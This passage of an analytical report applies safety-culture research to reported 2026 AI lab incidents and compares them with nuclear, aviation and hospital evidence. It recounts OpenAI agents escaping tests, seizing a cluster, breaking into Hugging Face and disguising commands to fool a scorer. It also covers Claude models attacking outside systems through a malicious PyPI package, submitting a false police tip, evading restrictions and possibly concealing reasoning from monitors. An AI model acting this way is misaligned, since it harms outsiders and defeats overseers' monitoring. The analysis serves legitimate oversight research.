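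The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers failed to meet. It might also have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI would probably have prevented most of this if it had classed the alert as severe and paused the test after half an hour.

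False alarms could make staff less likely to follow this rule, as they could at a refinery, and OpenAI has not published how often its monitors raise severe alerts by mistake. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. These tools would help when staff are asleep or overloaded, but not when staff review the evidence and wrongly judge it harmless.

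The company also accepted some costly delays. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to safety and security work, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. OpenAI acted on what it had learned, but only after an outside company was harmed.

### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, according to Mission Local.

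Under SB-53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident." The law counts a loss of control as one only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of hundreds of agents, but this did not count because nobody died or was injured. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes these incidents more broadly, as behavior that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system.

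Some of the agents also did something close to deceiving their developer, which SB 53 covers separately. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had managed to disguise some of their commands, always on a small scale, while trying to fool the automated scorer. However, deception counts under the law only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines one. A regulator could reasonably have decided that the theft of code and data did not indicate a risk of anything on that scale. One could also argue that agents able to break into one company on their own could do far worse to another.

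SB 53 addresses what models do inside a company mainly through forecasts. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. A developer will leave out any danger it has not recognized. If OpenAI did not believe in June that its agents might break into another company, it could not have warned the state about that risk.

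### Europe, New York and Illinois

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the incident, according to GovAI. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, and they do not make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A rival whose agents used a similar shared server would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

New York and Illinois will also have rules in force from the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will give developers with annual revenue above $500 million only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline will not apply to events that fall outside the definition of such an incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state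 law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Depending on the audits' scope, auditors could examine how staff respond to alerts, which METR did not examine.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI made seven recommendations, four of which bear directly on the warnings OpenAI missed.

The first two would widen what developers must report to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI might then have had to report both the internet access in May and the message board in June, since agents had got past a barrier without yet doing known harm to outsiders. A regulator who received both reports might have connected them when OpenAI did not. But somebody at OpenAI would first have had to recognize them as near misses. A legal duty to report gives a company a reason to train its staff in what to look for, but the staff still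 have to use their own judgment. The rules would also need a threshold, as nuclear regulators have, or the authorities could receive thousands of reports of trivial cheating during training.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. METR called for something similar after its own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Investigators with a legal mandate could also interview the people on call, and the company would have less control over the investigation's scope.

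GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The Federal Aviation Administration offers pilots a similar arrangement. The remaining recommendations cover tracing actions to particular agents, preserving data, and checking that developers carry out their plans and share what they learn.

### California's lawsuit

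Two days before OpenAI published its account, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and refusing to give investigators detailed information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

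OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The difference suggests that a government able to compel answers can learn what voluntary disclosure leaves out. Some of the other incidents may have been minor, and the state complains that it still lacks the details, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI hid its worst failures.

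The lawsuit could also make companies less open. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In October the company revealed that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers need to know both findings, but a lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had released.

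Even voluntary openness already involves compromises about what to publish. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI's investigators worked with outside lawyers, who would have had good reason to be wary of publishing employees' reasoning about a decision that ended badly. That might explain why the account of June 27 is so short, though nothing OpenAI has published confirms it.

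The aviation evidence only partly supports the worry. Dutch controllers reported less after prosecutors charged three of their colleagues, but those three faced criminal charges as individuals, whereas California is suing a company. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI, although a court could count violations in other ways. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations could cost it much more.

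The American waiver of penalties for pilots who report excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and it would not shield an airline that misled the public. A safe harbor for AI developers could have similar limits. If OpenAI had reported the message board to a regulator within days of June 27, it could have been protected from penalties for the isolation lapse. It would have remained liable for the later harm to Hugging Face and for any false statements about its safeguards. OpenAI would have had a reason to report while there was still time to prevent the break-in.

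## What a lab can know about risks it has hardly observed: Anthropic's review of unintended actions

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing past records of its own cybersecurity tests. The break-in probably prompted the review, which kept growing for the next three months. Most of what Anthropic found came to light only through this review.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

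The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a task) from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it a live connection.

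In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. SecurityWeek reported that 15 outside parties installed it. One was a security company that routinely installed packages to scan them for malware, according to Virtualization Review (2026). When the company's scanner ran the package, it copied the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real and stated that publishing the package would then be a real attack. It concluded that everything was simulated, partly because it thought the date, 2026, looked staged. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

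Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while assembling material for an independent review by METR. One contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

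Staff then looked for milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

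Anthropic attributed most of these actions to "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not disclose how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had read or in what share of runs Claude had misbehaved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether persistence is rare.

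### The false tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the site's tip form as if it might have information about a murder. The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police.

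Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic had taken 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards. They said their own procedures had limited the harm, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knew something about a homicide. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

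Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company had the transcript but had not analyzed it, and a safety information system has to analyze what it collects. The nine days are harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have warned the police before it finished investigating.

The barriers that held in Philadelphia and at PyPI, including a spam filter, belonged to other people. If Anthropic counted such events as harmless, it would be taking credit for those people's safeguards.

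Anthropic had already changed how it supervises tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also paused some training while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

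In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. It also began changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case it described. But this result, like OpenAI's calculation about its own monitors, covers only misbehavior the company already knew about. While internet access is off, Anthropic also can't use these tests to see how Claude behaves on live websites, which customers will let it use.

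### What an AI lab needs to be informed about

Reason's informed culture requires current knowledge of whatever determines the safety of the whole system. For an AI lab, this includes what its models have done, could do, and tend to do, and which safeguards are working. The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed suggest that a lab also needs to know how much of its models' activity nobody has examined.

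A lab can learn from incident logs which paths toward a catastrophe are open and which defenses have already failed. The logs are most useful when someone compares them. All four of Claude's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and an engineer who saw only one break-in would have had no reason to suspect the partner's other tests.

Staff reports can reveal a weakness before any model uses it. Anthropic found that its models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The person who set up each sandbox, or a colleague, could have noticed the mistake first. Staff can also explain why a mistake was easy to make, which is seldom clear from a transcript. But they can't report what they never see, and nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts.

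**Dangerous-capability tests** measure what a model could do if it tried, such as whether it could break into a well-defended network. They are the most direct way to learn that a catastrophe has become possible before one happens. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and a poor score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Labs have usually treated these tests as a condition for release, but Claude's break-ins happened during testing. A lab therefore needs some idea of a model's hacking ability before giving it tools, even inside the company.

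**Alignment tests** measure what a model tends to do when its instructions, its task and other people's interests conflict. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic described case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. Anthropic wanted "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats, so that developers can measure similar failures. Such a test can show that a model would take one step toward a catastrophe in a given situation, but not how often that situation will arise in real work.

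**Monitoring of internal use** helps to fill that gap. Anthropic's staff used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, heavily for coding and generating data. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of that model's safety documentation, reports that automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 percent. Even at rates this low, a company that generated 100 million responses could have up to 10,000 circumventions, so leaders need the count and the worst examples as well as the percentage.

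**Outside evaluators** set up their tests differently from the developer and have less incentive to find a model safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. An outside review can help even before it starts, as Anthropic found when it prepared transcripts for METR. But evaluators depend on the developer for access and see only a small part of what its models do.

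These kinds of information are useful to different people and go out of date at different speeds. Given the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI, a reasonable arrangement would be:

| Source | Who should see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | On-call responders and any outsiders affected; leaders and the board if a model gets out of its sandbox | Within hours, with a weekly review of all incidents together |
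| Staff reports | A safety office with no say over pay or dismissal, then whoever can fix the problem | A reply within two days |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whoever grants a model access inside the company, as well as those who decide on release | Before the model gets tools or internet access |
| Alignment tests | The same people, and the teams that train the model | Before internal use, and after each major change in training |
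| Monitoring of internal use | On-call responders; leaders for the totals | At once for a blocked action, monthly for totals |
| Outside evaluators | The board and the regulator, directly, as well as managers | The same day if outsiders are at risk, otherwise before the next release |

It matters that outside findings go straight to the board because managers under pressure to release a model may soften bad news. One manager spent only a few minutes of a summary on engineers' concerns about the foam that hit the space shuttle Columbia. But a board that receives every alert will soon stop reading them, so most alerts should go only to the people who can act on them.

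### When tests and monitors mislead

The value of an alignment test depends on whether the model would behave the same way outside it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which would make the result too reassuring. Claude's break-ins involved the opposite problem. Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a simulated one and may have been less careful as a result. A lab that trains a model to be relaxed in simulations also has to be sure that the model can tell when it is in one.

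To test how much the mistaken belief mattered, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and had Mythos 5 continue it. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is evidence against the explanation that it only misunderstood where it was. The evidence is limited because the altered transcript was itself a simulation, and the model may have suspected this.

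Investigators know that Mythos 5 had considered the danger only because the model wrote the thought down. Such evidence may become harder to get. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways visible reasoning may stop being informative. One is latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem without writing out the steps, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss them.

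Developers can also make the problem worse by training a model against a monitor, which can teach the model to hide the thoughts the monitor looks for, or by accidentally letting the reasoning influence the model's grades. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that badly specified rewards can have the same effect.

A lab could at least track how well its monitors are working. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the monitoring of visible reasoning into five successive conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators get worse together, the earliest failed condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Without such indicators, fewer alerts could mean that the model had improved or that the monitor could no longer interpret the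 model's reasoning.

Losing visible reasoning would weaken several sources of information at once. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK institute based on 25 expert interviews, examines how it could become harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterward. All three layers of defense now rely partly on reading what models write, so they are not fully separate.

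Claude's break-ins had a common cause of this kind, one wrong setting that opened the sandbox and made the other defenses useless. Everyone believed that the tests had no internet access, so Claude was told that nothing was real, and the safeguards that normally limit its hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. Staff also had less reason to closely watch what they thought was a sealed simulation.

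Anthropic's search had a similar weakness, because Claude reviewed transcripts that Claude models had produced. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the model could keep missing the same problems. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious incidents. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 percent, but if the second reviewer also misses half of what the first one missed, both will miss 5 percent. People could check a random sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared, and a model from another company could check more of them.

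### A precursor calculation for the PyPI attack

A nuclear analyst would treat the PyPI attack as a precursor and estimate how close it came to a catastrophe. One possible catastrophe is a package that spreads to critical systems, such as those of hospitals or power companies, and disables them.

| Step toward catastrophe | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The test is connected to the internet | 1 | It happened |
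| The model attacks real systems | 1 | It happened |
| Outsiders install the package | 1 | Fifteen did |
| The package reaches critical systems | Unknown | Depends on who installs it |
| PyPI fails to remove it in time | Unknown | One known success |
| The model goes on to do severe damage | Unknown | In all four incidents, Claude kept to its exercise |
| The developer fails to stop it | Close to 1 | Anthropic found the attack by searching transcripts afterward |

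An optimist might put the three unknown probabilities at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which multiply to a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophe. A pessimist might choose 1 in 20, 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but nothing Anthropic has published rules out either set. By the thresholds used for American reactors, the attack was either a significant precursor or far too minor to count as a precursor at all. The two results differ by a factor of 100,000, compared with about 17 for the plausible estimates for the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse.

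Anthropic and PyPI could estimate some of the missing numbers. PyPI could let researchers upload harmless imitations of malicious packages and record how many its checks caught and how quickly. A survey of who installs obscure packages would give a rough idea of how often such a package reaches a critical system. Claude's behavior is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic could replay the attack thousands of times from the moment Claude obtained the credentials, but it would have to guess how closely the replays resemble reality.

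It is also unclear how often such attacks begin. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while 9 runs out of 43 at the UK institute is about 1 in 5. These rates are not directly comparable, because Claude had no working connection in many of the 141,000 cases, perhaps most, and the institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, however mild. Anthropic has not published the useful figure, which would be the share of runs with a working connection in which Claude attacked a real system.

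The bound from zero events is weaker than it looks. Anthropic found nothing worse than the four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 worse incident per 160 million transcripts. At that rate, a lab would still expect three worse incidents in another 481 million transcripts. The first pass also looked only for signs of internet access, so the bound does not cover dangers such as a model falsifying safety research inside the company.

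### Whether small incidents predict large ones

The fourth break-in is the best evidence in Anthropic's review that one incident can warn of another. It happened in January, and the Mythos 5 attack almost certainly came later, because in the spring Anthropic still described Mythos Preview as its latest and most capable model. Both happened in tests from the same partner that had the same kind of faulty connection. If someone had noticed the January incident at once and checked the partner's other tests, Mythos 5 would probably never have reached PyPI. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were using the message board and reaching the internet weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

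Milder incidents may also share a cause with serious ones. A model that dodges a fee to finish a task and one that steals credentials to do so are both getting around an obstacle instead of stopping. If they differ mainly in their abilities and what they are connected to, the same habit will cause worse accidents in more capable models. A lab that reduces this persistence in minor cases might then prevent some serious ones. But Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, and nobody has yet shown that models with many minor violations go on to commit more major ones.

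BP's experience suggests that the kind of incident matters more than the number, since leaks at Texas City were a better guide to the risk of an explosion than falls and car accidents. The AI equivalent of a leak is a model getting past a barrier, even if it then does nothing harmful. Rude or inaccurate answers are more like the falls. They may deserve attention for other reasons, but a lab that reduced them would learn little about whether its sandboxes work.

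A stronger objection to relying on small incidents is that a model deliberately working against its developer, and good at hiding it, would avoid minor violations because they would give it away. Its log might be as clean as a harmless model's, and staff who relied on the log could grow more confident as the danger increased. Other catastrophes might also leave no trail inside the lab, for example if criminals stole a model and used it to design a weapon on their own computers.

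Current evidence does not suggest that Claude is this kind of hidden saboteur. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, and sometimes tried to stop the task. But an investigation that starts from visible incidents will mostly find models that do not hide them. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentioned rare cases of active concealment by earlier versions of the model, and judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. It based that judgment partly on a belief that the model's "deception capabilities" did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence." If a future model reaches that level, the company will need evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty.

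Despite this objection, incident data are probably the best available guide to accidents caused by overeager agents and leaky sandboxes, which account for most of the serious events that AI labs have disclosed. But they are a poor guide to deliberate, skillful sabotage. For that, a lab can create the failure itself and see whether its defenses catch it. In Anthropic's January 2026 study "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur," researchers tested their auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company. An overt saboteur is easier to catch, but researchers can repeat the test with models trained to be more careful.

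Anthropic could also have used planted failures to estimate how much its search had missed. Suppose staff had added 100 staged break-ins to the 481 million transcripts and the search had caught 80 of them. The four real break-ins it found would then suggest about five in all. If it had caught only 20, there would probably have been about 20 real ones, most of them still undiscovered. The estimate assumes that staged break-ins are as hard to find as real ones, which is unlikely if real models misbehave in ways nobody thought to stage. Still, a search that missed many staged break-ins would give managers a reason to stay wary even if it found no real ones.

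## Whether the components can be measured and predict safety

If Reason's components protect organizations, those that have more of them should have fewer serious accidents. Researchers can hardly ever check this directly because such accidents are rare. Suppose that, because of culture, each reactor in one half of America's 95 had a yearly risk of core damage of 1 in 10,000, and each reactor in the other half had a risk of 1 in 1,000. There would still be about a 60 percent chance that neither half had any core damage in a decade. Researchers therefore compare culture with smaller and more common problems, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns or infections after surgery.

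### The survey of American nuclear plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff and long-term contractors at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the country's operating plants. In the summer of 2010, they invited 6,333 randomly chosen people, and 2,876 gave usable answers.

Respondents rated their agreement with 110 statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers kept 60 for the main analysis. These covered nine topics, including management's commitment to safety, the quality of training, and whether people questioned what they saw. Some statements were close to Reason's ideas of reporting and just cultures, such as one about not being afraid to tell a supervisor about one's own mistake. None of the topics covered whether authority passes to experts in an emergency.

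Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance, in the same year and the next. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that they fit a straight line exactly, with one falling as the other rises. The table gives the correlations between the overall culture score and eight of the performance measures.

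| Problem at the plant | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings about failure to identify and fix problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
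| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Over both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about one. But the relationships are modest, since a correlation of −0.37 means culture scores account for about 14 percent of the variation in shutdowns. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant in the worse half for culture would have about a 62 percent chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns too, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

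Staff injuries were not significantly linked with culture in either year, and in 2010 they had the weakest link. This is consistent with Texas City, where a low injury rate did not reflect the risk of an explosion.

A correlation at one time cannot show cause and effect. A good culture may prevent shutdowns, but a year of shutdowns may also make staff think worse of their managers, or an old and underfunded plant may have both shutdowns and a poor culture. The 2011 figures help a little because they came after the survey. However, a plant in trouble in 2010 was probably still in trouble a year later, and Morrow and colleagues did not adjust for this or draw a causal conclusion. Some of the correlations were also unstable. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but its correlation with shutdowns in 2011 was only −0.09.

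Some of the performance measures also overlap with culture. NRC inspectors label findings by underlying weaknesses, such as poor decision-making, that the agency considers related to safety culture. Counts of allegations are as ambiguous as any other count of reports. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better evidence, and each correlated significantly with the culture score in both years.

Morrow and colleagues also describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin that examined the steps linking culture to accidents. Groups with better perceptions of safety became more motivated and behaved more safely, and safer behavior predicted fewer accidents the next year. But the perceptions did not predict accidents directly, perhaps because the effect weakens at each step.

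### Hospital surveys

Hospitals have collected much more data. In 2004 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released a staff survey that thousands of hospitals have since used. Its original version has separate scales for non-punitive responses to error, how often staff report events, and organizational learning, which roughly match Reason's just, reporting and learning components. According to AHRQ's *SOPS® Hospital Survey*, a federal patient safety measure now calls for hospitals to survey their safety culture every year or two.

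Hospitals tend to score lowest on the survey scale closest to a just culture. *Healthcare Professional's Perception of Patient Safety* (Okuyama, Galvao and Silva, 2018) combined 59 studies from around the world, covering 755,415 staff, and found that non-punitive response to error had the lowest score of the survey's 12 scales. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* gives American results for 2024, in which more than 80 percent of respondents said staff worked together effectively, but only 64 percent said leaders treated people fairly after mistakes and helped them learn.

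It is less clear whether better scores mean safer patients. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies. In 76 percent of them, better culture scores went with fewer adverse events, which are harms caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. The other 24 percent found no such link.

The 76 percent probably overstates the evidence, because Vikan and colleagues counted a study as positive even if only some scales were linked to only some kinds of harm. A study that compares 12 scales with three kinds of harm makes 36 comparisons. If culture had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the study would still have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one significant result linking better culture to less harm. One study counted as positive found fewer patient falls where teamwork scored higher,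 but more falls where staff rated management's support for safety higher.

All but two of the 34 studies were cross-sectional, so, like the nuclear survey, they cannot establish cause and effect. Many were also small. Across seven Minnesota hospitals, organizational learning scores had a correlation of −0.95 with infections after colon surgery, which is implausibly strong and would probably shrink in a larger sample. A study of 62 emergency departments found no link between culture and preventable harm, but departments with better scores intercepted more errors before they hurt anyone. An earlier review, from 2013, pooled ten studies and found no significant relationship.

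Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two Norwegian hospital departments and found fewer adverse events in the one with lower culture scores. Two departments are too few to refute the theory that a better safety culture reduces adverse events, but a manager who had seen only the survey would have tried to improve the department that had fewer of them.

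Research on psychological safety, the belief that people can speak openly at work, is no more conclusive. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found nine studies that used objective measures. Five reported a significant relationship with psychological safety, but several of these measured how many errors staff reported, which depends on both how many errors occur and how willing staff are to report them. In one radiation clinic, doctors felt safest speaking up, yet groups that felt less safe used the reporting system more.

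### Testing the components together

None of this research tests Reason's five components as a set. Researchers usually measure the dimensions their questionnaire covers, and Vikan and colleagues cite a review of 127 questionnaires, none of which covered every dimension of patient safety culture. A literature review for the NRC by PNNL, a US government laboratory, called for more attention to how the traits of a safety culture interact.

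Such a test would need many organizations. An informed culture is the result of the other four, so a researcher would start with those. If each can be strong or weak, there are 16 combinations, and 63 nuclear sites would average about four per combination. In practice many combinations would be empty, because good scores tend to go together. In the nuclear survey, the scores for management commitment and decision-making had a correlation of 0.93, which makes it nearly impossible to separate their effects.

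The evidence suggests that workplaces whose staff describe a better culture tend to have somewhat fewer operating problems. It does not show that adding a missing component would prevent a disaster.

### Scoring AI companies' frameworks

Nobody has published a comparable staff survey across AI companies, so outsiders mostly judge them by their documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

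Risk culture is one of the topics under governance, where the median score was 20 percent. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75 percent, so better commitments are possible. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which is a serious gap because their worst dangers may not have been identified yet.

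The scores measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may have careful habits it never wrote down, or a good policy that changes little, like the "Just Culture" policy at Texas City.

The law may also make the documents less informative. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

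### What auditors could look for

Auditors with access to a company's staff and records could check what it actually does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the whole organization, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. The auditors would read governance records and interview staff. They would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture in depth, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases.

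The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet achievable.

American nuclear regulation offers a model for auditing safety culture. The NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* says the agency strengthened its ability to detect cultural weaknesses during inspections after the discovery of the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse. At the time of the 2010 survey, four findings within 12 months that shared an underlying weakness could count as a theme, and the agency then considered whether the owner was doing enough about it. Auditors of AI companies could similarly look for repeated causes, such as sandboxes that staff keep setting up wrongly. They could also trace a sample of alerts and staff concerns to the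 final decisions. At OpenAI, this might have shown why the test continued after the June 27 alert.

Reason had his own questions for a manager who believes the company already has all the components. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, he imagined one with a good injury record who ticks them off one by one, and suggested asking:

- Which board members are responsible for preventing organizational accidents, as opposed to ordinary workplace injuries?
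- Does every regular board meeting discuss the subject?
- Does the company have a way to calculate what accidents and unsafe acts cost it?
- Who analyzes and circulates safety information, how many levels below the chief executive is that person, and what staff and budget do they have?
- Is a safety post a good career move, or an "oubliette for spent forces"?
- Does the company have its own experts on human error and on how organizations fail, and if so, how many?
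- Who decides on discipline, do the employee's peers take part, and is there an appeal?

Auditors could verify most of the answers from budgets, organization charts and promotion records, which are harder to fake than a statement of values. NASA would have had to explain why its safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. But good answers would not prove that anyone listens to the safety staff, because a safety chief can report directly to the chief executive and still be routinely overruled.

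### Circular explanations

Investigators often diagnose a bad culture only after an accident. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), for example, concluded that the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture was an important cause of the disaster. If the main evidence of a weak culture is the accident itself, the explanation is circular. Investigators also seldom check whether similar organizations without accidents have the same faults.

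TEPCO's culture may help explain why neither of its two Fukushima plants was ready for the tsunami. It does not easily explain why only one had meltdowns, since the other avoided them largely because a power line survived.

Hindsight cannot influence evidence recorded before an accident. Months before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, consultants recorded that workers there feared a catastrophe. But this is one case, and nobody knows how many refineries with equally frightened workers never exploded. Reason had no comparable evidence for his claim about culture and airline accidents.

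### Power and money

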